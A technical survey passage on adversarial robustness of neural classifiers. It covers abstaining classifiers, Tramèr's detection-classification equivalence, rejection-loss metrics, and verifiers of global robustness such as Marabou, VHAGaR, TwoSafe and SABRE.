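Balcan and colleagues also give a condition under which the rule declines few genuine inputs. If a limited number of balls of radius $r/2$ cover nearly all of each class, and each ball contains enough of the data, a large training set will probably include an example from every ball. Any new input in a ball is then within $r$ of that example, so the rule classifies it.

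Balcan and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour rule on CIFAR-10 with 512-dimensional representations. An ordinary linear classifier made 5.6% errors on unaltered images, but the attacker could defeat it on every image. With a cut-off of 2.0, the rule reduced the attacker's success to 33.4%, still far above the theoretical bound because some training examples of different classes lay close together. After they deleted examples within 2.0 of another class, the attacker's success fell to 4.8%, with 4.1% errors and 3.3% "don't know" answers on unaltered images.

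The 4.8% failure rate does not include forced abstentions. In this model, the attacker can force "don't know" on every image, because moving an image far enough along any line takes it far from all the training examples. If forced abstentions counted as failures, the rule would fail on 100% of the images, the same as the linear classifier. The proof that abstaining helps is valid, but it shows only that the classifier can replace wrong answers with no answer.

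### A factor of two in the radius

When the attacker can move an input only a limited distance, the advantage of abstaining turns out to be modest. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a classifier with a ⊥ output robust on a data point if it classifies that point correctly and gives every input within ε either the same class or ⊥. From such a classifier he builds another that never declines and is robust at ε/2. It handles an input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

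1. If the original classifier gives $\hat x$ a class, return that class.
2. If it returns ⊥, search all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that gets a class, and return that class.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved a data point $x$ by at most ε/2 to reach $\hat x$. The search always finds an input, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and has a class. Any other input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of $x$, so its class must also be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct.

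He also proves a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into one that is robust at ε, if the new one may return ⊥, by declining every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof uses a point halfway between two inputs, so it needs the same convexity as the earlier midpoint arguments. The new classifier also declines some unaltered inputs, and the only unaltered inputs it classifies correctly are those on which the old one was robust.

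The one-number classifier shows the equivalence. If it never declines, 33% of inputs fail at ε = 1 and 17% fail at ε = 0.5. With the gap from −0.5 to 0.5, the failure rate at ε = 1 is also 17%, and the failures are the inputs in the gap.

Removing ⊥ in this way is consistent with the impossibility of global robustness without it, because Tramèr measures robustness at data points and averages over them. His new classifier still has a decision boundary, so it assigns some close inputs to different classes. In the one-number example, its search labels 0.2 "positive" and −0.2 "negative", although they are only 0.4 apart. Such pairs add to the failure rate only to the extent that data points lie near the boundary, whereas a single pair anywhere in the input space refutes global robustness.

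The search in the second step can take an impractical amount of computation because it must examine a whole neighbourhood in a space with thousands of dimensions. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative. Researchers seem to lack data for robust classification more than they lack computing power, and adversarial training already achieves perfect robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. A detector with excellent results would therefore imply a surprisingly good classifier, even if a slow one. Tramèr admits that he is arguing from experience and has not proved this.

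He used it to check 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was 75% on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best existing one had 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to them, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. The prediction was close for methods with mathematical certificates. A certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

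The large advantage that Balcan and colleagues find for abstention is compatible with this result because their attacker has no maximum distance to halve. A search along the attacker's line would recover the correct class, but the classifier has no access to which line the attacker was given.

### Charging more for small changes

Tramèr's measure also doesn't lower a classifier's score when an attacker forces it to output ⊥. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues show that this can be very misleading. A classifier trained with CCAT, a method that teaches it to have low confidence on attacked images, rejected only 1.82% of unaltered MNIST digits and reached 75.50% robust accuracy by this measure at ε = 0.4. But changing each pixel by at most 0.02 was enough to make it reject 99.30% of the test digits.

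They therefore introduce a rejection loss $\ell(u)$, the price of rejecting an input that the attacker has changed by $u$. It never increases with $u$. One version charges the full price of 1 up to a chosen size and nothing beyond it. Another falls gradually from 1 to 0:

$$\ell(u)=\Big(1-\frac{u}{\varepsilon}\Big)^k.$$

A wrong class has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of $\ell(u)$. For each data point, the attacker chooses the outcome with the larger loss, and the total robust loss is the average of these losses over the data.

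The right penalty for abstaining varies between applications, so they recommend reporting a curve. For each $a$ between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of data points for which some change of size up to $a\varepsilon$ leads to a wrong class or ⊥, or some change of size up to $\varepsilon$ leads to a wrong class. At $a=0$ this is Tramèr's measure, and at $a=1$ every forced abstention counts as a full error. With the gradual penalty and $k=1$, the total robust loss is the unweighted average of the curve.

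The table shows these measures for the one-number classifier at ε = 1, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3. All figures except the widths are percentages. "Half-width" is the distance from the boundary to the edge of the ⊥ region.

| Half-width | ⊥ without an attack | Loss if forced ⊥ is free | Loss with gradual price, $k=1$ | Loss if forced ⊥ counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
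| 0.25 | 8 | 25 | 29 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 50 | 67 |

The best half-width is 0.5 if forced abstention carries no penalty and 0.25 if the penalty is gradual. If forced abstention carries the full penalty, the classifier does best by never abstaining.

For two classes, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues prove a general version. If a classifier declines within $b\varepsilon$ of its boundary, its value on the curve at $a$ is no higher than the failure rate of the original classifier, without ⊥, for changes of size

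$$\max\{(a+b)\,\varepsilon,\ (1-b)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

With $a=0$ and $b=1/2$, this equals ε/2, which matches Tramèr's factor of two. If every data point is on the correct side of the boundary and at least 0.75ε from it, then $b=1/4$ gives a classifier that keeps the right class for all changes up to ε/2 and never gives a wrong class for larger changes up to ε.

Their own defence applies Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary rule with a small radius. They tested it against attacks that try to force a rejection, for example by lowering the network's confidence, and attacks that try to get a wrong answer accepted. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its total robust loss was 0.429 when only rejections of unaltered images were penalised, against 0.500 for the best competitor. Also penalising rejections of images changed by up to 5% of ε left both figures the same but raised CCAT's loss from 0.723 to 1.000. On MNIST,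 with the gradual penalty and $k=2$, the defence did worse than most competitors because it tended to reject images with larger changes that the others classified correctly.

If the penalty for declining to classify falls as the change to the input grows, it reflects how hard the altered input is to classify rather than the harm to the user. A car that stops for an unreadable sign loses the same time whether the sticker was large or small. An attacker who wants to cause delays will make a change large enough to avoid the penalty. For systems in which a lost decision is harmful, the relevant value is therefore the one at $a=1$.

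A GloRo Net's existing certificates can guarantee that small changes to an input won't force the network to abstain. If an input passes the network's test at radius $\varepsilon+u$, every input within $u$ of it passes at radius $\varepsilon$, because the predicted class's lead over each rival shrinks by no more than the test allows for. No change up to $u$ can therefore produce ⊥. LipNeXt has a VRA of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, three times the usual 36/255. If ⊥ is set at the usual radius, at least 55.8% of the test images therefore keep their correct class under any change up to 72/255.

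### Rejection by confidence in 2026

Classifiers without certificates usually decline based on a confidence or uncertainty score, and recent work tests whether that score remains reliable under attack. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), these classifiers are usually judged on both the quality of their predictions and the share of inputs that receive one.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six existing adversarial training methods in this way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its main measure is the share of inputs that receive an accepted wrong answer, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. One method improved average accuracy on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images from 68.05% to 69.90%, but slightly worsened this measure, from 7.85 to 8.00, because the network's uncertainty became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

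Forced abstention lowers a network's coverage, the share of images it answers. In tests that held the error rate at 5%, three of the existing methods could answer 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked images, so even the best of these had to decline about three quarters of them.

Sournac and colleagues' own method trains the network to keep both its class probabilities and its overall certainty stable under attack. Average accuracy rose to 71.84% and the uncertainty measure fell to 6.52, against 70.29% and 7.68 for the best earlier compromise. They evaluated the method mainly with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that try to change the label. An attacker who also tries to keep the uncertainty below the threshold, or who only tries to push it above, could do more damage than these figures reflect.

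## What verifiers have proved, and for how large a network

Several groups have built verifiers, programs that try to prove a global property of an existing network. Testing cannot prove such a property because there are infinitely many pairs of close inputs. The verifiers described here handle networks of a few dozen to about two thousand neurons, which is tiny for image recognition.

### Two copies of one network

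Most of these verifiers use self-composition, a technique from computer security. The verifier copies the network and its weights, then treats the two copies as one larger network that takes a pair of inputs. It searches for a pair of close inputs that breaks the property. One run of the larger network contains two runs of the original, so a 2-safety property of the original becomes an ordinary property of the larger network.

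For the one-number classifier at τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, such a search would find the earlier pair 1.1 and −0.4, which violates the asymmetric property. At ε = 1 it would find no violation, because every input within 1 of a confident input shares its label.

Real networks are harder to verify because $n$ ReLU neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, and two copies of the network have up to $2^{2n}$. With 15 neurons, one copy has up to about 33,000 combinations and the pair has up to about a billion. Verifiers therefore need ways to rule out many combinations at once.

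A verifier may prove that no violating pair exists, which means the network is safe for the chosen ε and threshold. It may instead find a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the two inputs. If it runs out of time, memory or precision, it returns "unknown".

### Replacing softmax with straight lines

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues verified the asymmetric property with Marabou, a solver that handles sums, maxima and ReLU but not the exponentials in softmax. They first bounded the confidence using the margin. For a margin $M$ and $m$ classes,

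$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-M}}\;\le\;\text{confidence}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}.$$

The lower limit is the worst case described earlier, in which all the losing classes tie. Both limits are logistic curves, which the method approximates to within 0.005 using 35 straight segments.

The verifier uses the lower limit as its estimate of the confidence. The estimate can be too low by as much as the largest gap between the two limits, which simplifies to

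$$\frac{\sqrt{m-1}-1}{\sqrt{m-1}+1}.$$

The error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold τ, the verifier has to subtract the error from τ and prove the property at the lower value. With five classes, certifying a threshold of 0.9 requires a proof at 0.57. The soundness theorem also assumes an estimated confidence above one half, so with ten classes it covers no threshold below 1. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five classes.

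The straight segments add at most 0.01 to the error, which Athavale and colleagues (2026) leave out when they call the two-class case exact. They describe the error as growing linearly with the number of classes and reaching 0.40 at five. The formula gives 0.33, or 0.34 with the segments, and its growth is slower than linear.

The error affected a fairness check by Athavale and colleagues. They trained a three-class network on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and used Marabou to check whether changing a defendant's ethnicity could change the class. Marabou took almost three hours to prove that it could not when the confidence was above 0.999. At a threshold of 0.99, it returned a counterexample whose true confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair at 0.999, but whether it is fair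 at thresholds in between is unknown.

The robustness tests used this network and three others trained on tables of personal data, each with up to 50 neurons. Three of the four passed at every confidence threshold above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. The fourth, which rates credit applicants, had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 but passed above 0.75. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds.

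The proof for the credit network may protect no inputs. Athavale and colleagues state that the network is robust at a confidence threshold of 0.75 "for all input distances". If this is literally true, a single input with confidence above 0.75 would require every other input to have the same class. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes, so no input would have confidence above 0.75. This follows only if no feature has a range wider than 1.0, the largest change they tested. The paper warns that a network with low confidence can pass vacuously, but treats this as a separate problem of calibration.

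### Closing in on the lowest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a verifier called VHAGaR to find the lowest margin threshold δ at which a class is safe. It uses mixed-integer programming, which maximizes or minimizes a quantity under constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Here each ReLU neuron in each copy of the network has a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.

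These solvers cannot handle a requirement that begins "for all inputs", so VHAGaR searches for the highest margin at which a permitted change can still alter the class. The lowest safe δ exceeds that margin by the smallest step the computer can represent.

The solver keeps a lower and an upper limit on the answer and narrows the gap between them. For the positive class of the one-number classifier at ε = 1.5, the answer is 1.5. If the solver finds that a change can move 1.4 to −0.1, the answer must be higher than 1.4. If it also shows that no counterexample starts from a margin above 2, the answer is at most 2. If the user stops the solver at this point, every threshold above 2 is proved, every threshold up to 1.4 is refuted, and those in between remain unknown. With enough time, the two limits meet at 1.5.

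VHAGaR saves time by working out how the copies are related. Suppose the permitted change blackens one corner pixel of a 4 × 4 image, and the first layer has four neurons that each take input from a different quarter of the image. The three neurons that do not take input from the corner have the same value in both copies, so each needs one on-off variable instead of two. If the fourth gives the corner pixel a positive weight, its value can only fall. In the next layer, the value of a neuron that adds this value can also only fall, and the value of one that subtracts it can only rise. The solver can discard any combination that breaks these rules.

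These relations are easy to find for a black square or a change in brightness. If every pixel can move up or down by ε, the inputs imply no such order, and VHAGaR has to solve extra optimisation problems to look for relations between neurons.

VHAGaR also runs an attack before the main search. Because there is no given image to alter, the attack starts from as many as 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins, some from a dataset and some random. It adjusts both the inputs and the changes to them, trying to raise each input's margin while the altered version still gets the wrong class. The highest margin found gives the solver a starting lower limit. VHAGaR also suggests initial values for the solver's on-off variables, based on which neurons are nearly always on, or nearly always off, in the successful examples.

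The two limits met within 72 seconds on an MNIST network with 540 neurons when the change was a black square. Without the relations and the attack, they were still far apart after ten minutes.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on six image networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, allowing three hours for each problem. The average gap between the limits was 1.9. They also extended Marabou with a binary search so that it could attempt the same task, and its average gap was 154.7. VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. The gaps are in units of score, so 1.9 could be narrow for one network and wide for another, depending on the network's usual margins. The comparison with Marabou avoids this difficulty because both verifiers ran on the same networks.

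Sampling can supply only a lower limit, and VHAGaR's lower limits were on average 9 times higher than those from dataset images and 26 times higher than those from random inputs. Both kinds of sample therefore mostly missed the most fragile high-margin inputs. If an attacker can submit any input, that is a reason to use a verifier, but some of the missed inputs may be meaningless noise.

### Following the difference between two runs

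TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues presented in June 2026, gives up exactness for speed. It computes a region certain to contain every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, then checks the property on that region instead of going through the on-off combinations.

The regions are zonotopes, in which each number is a centre plus multiples of coefficients that can each take any value from −1 to 1. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 is $0.5+0.5a$. Several numbers can share a coefficient, so the zonotope records how they depend on each other.

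A weighted sum of such numbers has the same form, so most of a layer's calculation is exact. ReLU is also exact if its input cannot change sign. Otherwise the zonotope has to enclose the bend in the function. If the input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between $z/2$ and $z/2+1/2$, so one can describe it as

$$\frac z2+\frac14+\frac e4,$$

where $e$ is a new coefficient that stands for the error.

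The errors make comparisons between two runs less precise. If a verifier analyses each run separately, the runs have different error coefficients, $e$ and $e'$, so the calculated outputs of this neuron could differ by up to 0.5 even for identical inputs. TwoSafe therefore carries a third zonotope for the difference between the runs and updates it layer by layer. For identical inputs, the difference starts at 0 and stays there. Teuber and colleagues had used this method to compare two networks on the same input. Global robustness compares one network's outputs on two inputs, so the difference no longer starts at 0, and TwoSafe needs a new way to describe the input pairs.

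### The halo encoding

Suppose an input can be any number from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.1. The zonotopes must then cover exactly the pairs $x,x'$ in this interval that differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues show that the obvious encodings fail:

- If both inputs are $0.5+0.5a$, they are always equal. The verifier would ignore every pair that matters and could approve an unsafe network.
- If the inputs are $0.5+0.5a$ and $0.5+0.5b$, they can differ by as much as 1. The verifier has lost the information that they are close, and its estimates become very loose.
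- If $x'$ is $x$ plus up to 0.1 either way, it can range from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier may then report counterexamples that are not valid inputs. Shrinking the range of $x$ to prevent this would leave out the values below 0.1 and above 0.9.

Their solution, the differential halo zonotope, gives the two inputs a common centre and lets each move half of ε away from it:

$$x=0.5+0.45a+0.05b,\qquad x'=0.5+0.45a+0.05c.$$

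The centre runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so each input can take any value from 0 to 1 and none outside that interval. The two inputs differ by $0.05b-0.05c$, which is at most 0.1. Every permitted pair also has a suitable centre, which is the midpoint for most pairs and 0.05 or 0.95 for pairs near the ends of the interval. For example, a centre of 0.05 works for the pair 0 and 0.02 because both inputs lie within 0.05 of it. Athavale and colleagues checked the general proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. For inputs with many features, TwoSafe uses the same encoding for each feature.

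### Checking a region and splitting it

After the last layer, TwoSafe uses a solver to check, for each pair of different classes, whether the first run could favour one class and the second run the other. Both runs must have the required margin, $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, as derived earlier, and the difference between them must be one that the third zonotope allows. For the asymmetric property, the second run needs no margin.

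TwoSafe avoids the subtraction that weakened the 2024 method. With five classes and τ = 0.9, the 2024 method must check every input with a margin above about 1.65, while TwoSafe checks only those above 2.20. TwoSafe's rule follows from the upper limit on confidence that the 2024 paper had already proved.

If the solver finds no such pair of outputs, the region is safe. If it finds one, TwoSafe runs the real network on the corresponding inputs and ends the search if the violation is real. Otherwise, the zonotopes were too loose, so TwoSafe splits the region in two and tries again.

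The natural split, which checks the inputs from 0 to 0.5 and then those from 0.5 to 1, is unsound. A classifier might answer A below 0.5 and B above it, with high confidence almost up to the boundary. Each half contains only one class, so both would pass. The violating pairs, such as 0.48 and 0.52, have one input in each half, so the verifier would never compare them.

TwoSafe splits the coefficients instead. If it splits $a$ at 0, the centre runs from 0.05 to 0.5 in one part and from 0.5 to 0.95 in the other. The inputs then run from 0 to 0.55 in the first part and from 0.45 to 1 in the second, so some pairs, such as 0.48 and 0.52, belong to both. In general, every permitted pair belongs to at least one part, so proving the property for both parts proves it for all permitted pairs.

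### Results up to 500 ReLU neurons

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks. The smallest, Law, has seven ReLU neurons and predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam. LHC has 80 ReLU neurons and uses 16 inputs to classify particles at the CERN laboratory. The ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs. HAR has 500 ReLU neurons and uses 561 sensor readings to recognise what a person is doing, such as walking or standing. The table gives some results for the three larger networks, obtained with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory.

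| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
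| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timed out | timed out |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7 s |

The 2024 method had handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons, according to the 2026 paper. The 2024 paper gives the figure as up to 50, perhaps because it also counts inputs and outputs. TwoSafe and the 2024 method took about the same time on Law. On LHC the 2024 method reported false counterexamples at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, and on HAR it ran out of memory every time. TwoSafe is therefore a large improvement on the 2024 method, the only one its developers compared it with. VHAGaR's largest network has about four times as many neurons as the HAR network, but blackening a small square is a different task from changing 561 inputs at once.

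A higher threshold usually makes the proof faster because fewer inputs must be proved robust. On ACAS Xu, raising the threshold τ from 0.7 to 0.99 cut the proof time for the asymmetric property from almost two hours to three minutes. For the symmetric property, TwoSafe split the region 168,798 times at τ = 0.6 and 2,838 times at τ = 0.99. It did not have to split the region for any of the HAR proofs.

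Some results missing from the table follow from others. The HAR counterexample at τ = 0.6 consists of two close inputs with different labels, both classified with confidence above 0.6. That pair also violates the asymmetric property, which TwoSafe ran out of memory trying to check. An asymmetric proof on a box of inputs implies the symmetric property at twice the ε, by the midpoint argument. The 2.5-second asymmetric proof for HAR at τ = 0.99 therefore proves the symmetric property at ε = 0.02, a stronger result than the separate 7-second proof at ε = 0.01. On LHC, the 0.7-second asymmetric proof made the 38-second symmetric one unnecessary. Someone who needs only the symmetric property may save time by trying to prove the asymmetric one first.

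The ACAS Xu results are "global" only within a small box. The paper gives the normalised input range as −1 to 1, but the proofs cover only 0.6 to 0.6799 for the first input, −0.5 to 0.5 for the next two, and intervals 0.05 wide for the last two. The box takes up about six millionths of the full input volume. The guarantee may also apply to no inputs at all, because, as noted earlier, TwoSafe found no confident input in the box.

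The HAR result covers the whole normalised input space and is the more convincing of the two, but its ε of 0.01 is only 1/200 of each sensor reading's range, which runs from −1 to 1. The network's developers also trained it with a penalty on the size of its weights, which other research had found makes verification easier. A network with 500 ReLU neurons trained without that penalty might be harder to verify.

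### What "unknown" leaves open

For the symmetric property of HAR at ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found a counterexample at τ = 0.6, timed out at 0.7 and 0.8, and proved the property at 0.9 and 0.99. The network was the same each time and assigned one of six activities to every set of readings.

"Unknown" at τ = 0.8 therefore means that the verifier has not determined whether two confident regions with different labels come within 0.01 of each other anywhere, not that the network leaves a region unclassified. The property exempts inputs with a confidence of 0.8 or less, and running the network is enough to identify them. A faster computer could resolve the unknown result without changing the network's outputs.

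If TwoSafe runs out of time, it can return "unknown" even after proving most of the input space safe, because a remaining set of unresolved input pairs could contain a violation. The network treats those inputs like any others. An operator cannot make the system safe by rejecting "unknown" inputs, because the verdict does not apply to individual inputs.

In a GloRo Net, by contrast, a weakness of the test does enlarge the unclassified region, because every failed test produces ⊥.

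### Splitting on the difference

SABRE, the verifier that Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, checks the limit on score changes instead of a confidence property. One of their examples is an adaptive cruise controller, which should respond similarly to similar traffic.

SABRE uses branch and bound. It estimates the largest possible change and splits the problem whenever the estimate is too loose for a proof. Before splitting, it runs the network on the pair of inputs that produced the estimate to check whether they violate the limit. SABRE splits on whether the value entering a neuron is higher in the first run or the second, while earlier verifiers of this type split on whether the neuron is on or off in one of the runs.

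The reason is how ReLU treats differences. If the values entering a neuron in the two runs differ by $d$, the values leaving it differ by between 0 and $d$. When $d$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the possible pairs of input and output differences form two triangles that touch at zero. The straight lines that enclose both triangles also allow an output difference of up to 0.5 at $d=0$, where the true difference is 0. When SABRE treats positive and negative $d$ separately, each case is a single triangle, which straight lines describe exactly.

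The order of the splits matters because some neurons affect the final estimate far more than others. SABRE predicts the effect of each split from the dual, a related optimisation problem whose terms measure how much each neuron adds to the estimate. This takes much less computation than trying every split.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems involving ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It solved more problems in less time than verifiers that split on individual neurons, and it also did better than choosing splits at random. But SABRE splits only on differences between runs, so its description of each run stays approximate. It can therefore return "unknown" for a true property however long it runs.

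We can still use SABRE proofs to apply the earlier rule that an input with a margin above 2β keeps its label. This takes one proof per class, because the limit β must hold for every score.

One can also rewrite a property so that existing verifiers can check it. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, express global robustness, Lipschitz continuity, monotonicity and a form of fairness in a common format. Existing verifiers can check properties in this format if they accept general computational graphs, meaning networks of calculations that need not form a single chain of layers. The double network of self-composition is one such graph. The encoding lets these verifiers check more properties, but it does not shrink the search, which still covers two free inputs.

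### Verifying afterwards or building robustness in

These verifiers don't change the network, so its labels stay the same. The operator of a verified network only has to compare each confidence or margin with the threshold. But the proof applies to one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. For ACAS Xu at τ = 0.7, that could take another two hours.

A GloRo Net needs no such proof, because the guarantee follows from how it is built. So the method extends to networks as large as LipNeXt, while the verifiers handle at most a few thousand neurons. The drawback is that the network has to be trained under a limit on its steepness.

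The two approaches overlap, since a Lipschitz bound also yields a valid margin threshold for a finished network. But after ordinary training, that threshold is usually so high that hardly any input reaches it. VHAGaR takes hours to find a much lower threshold for the same network. An approach between the two is to train a network to be easy to verify, as HAR's developers did by penalizing its weights.

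Verification also has an advantage for changes that are large in distance but simple to describe. A black square of 3 × 3 pixels over a white area changes nine values from 1 to 0, a straight-line distance of 3. Leino and colleagues certified MNIST digits at two radii, the larger of which was 1.58. A GloRo Net would have to be robust to every change of length 3 to cover the square, including many that would turn one digit into another. VHAGaR checks only the square, and for one convolutional MNIST network it found the exact margin above which the square cannot turn a 2 into a 3.
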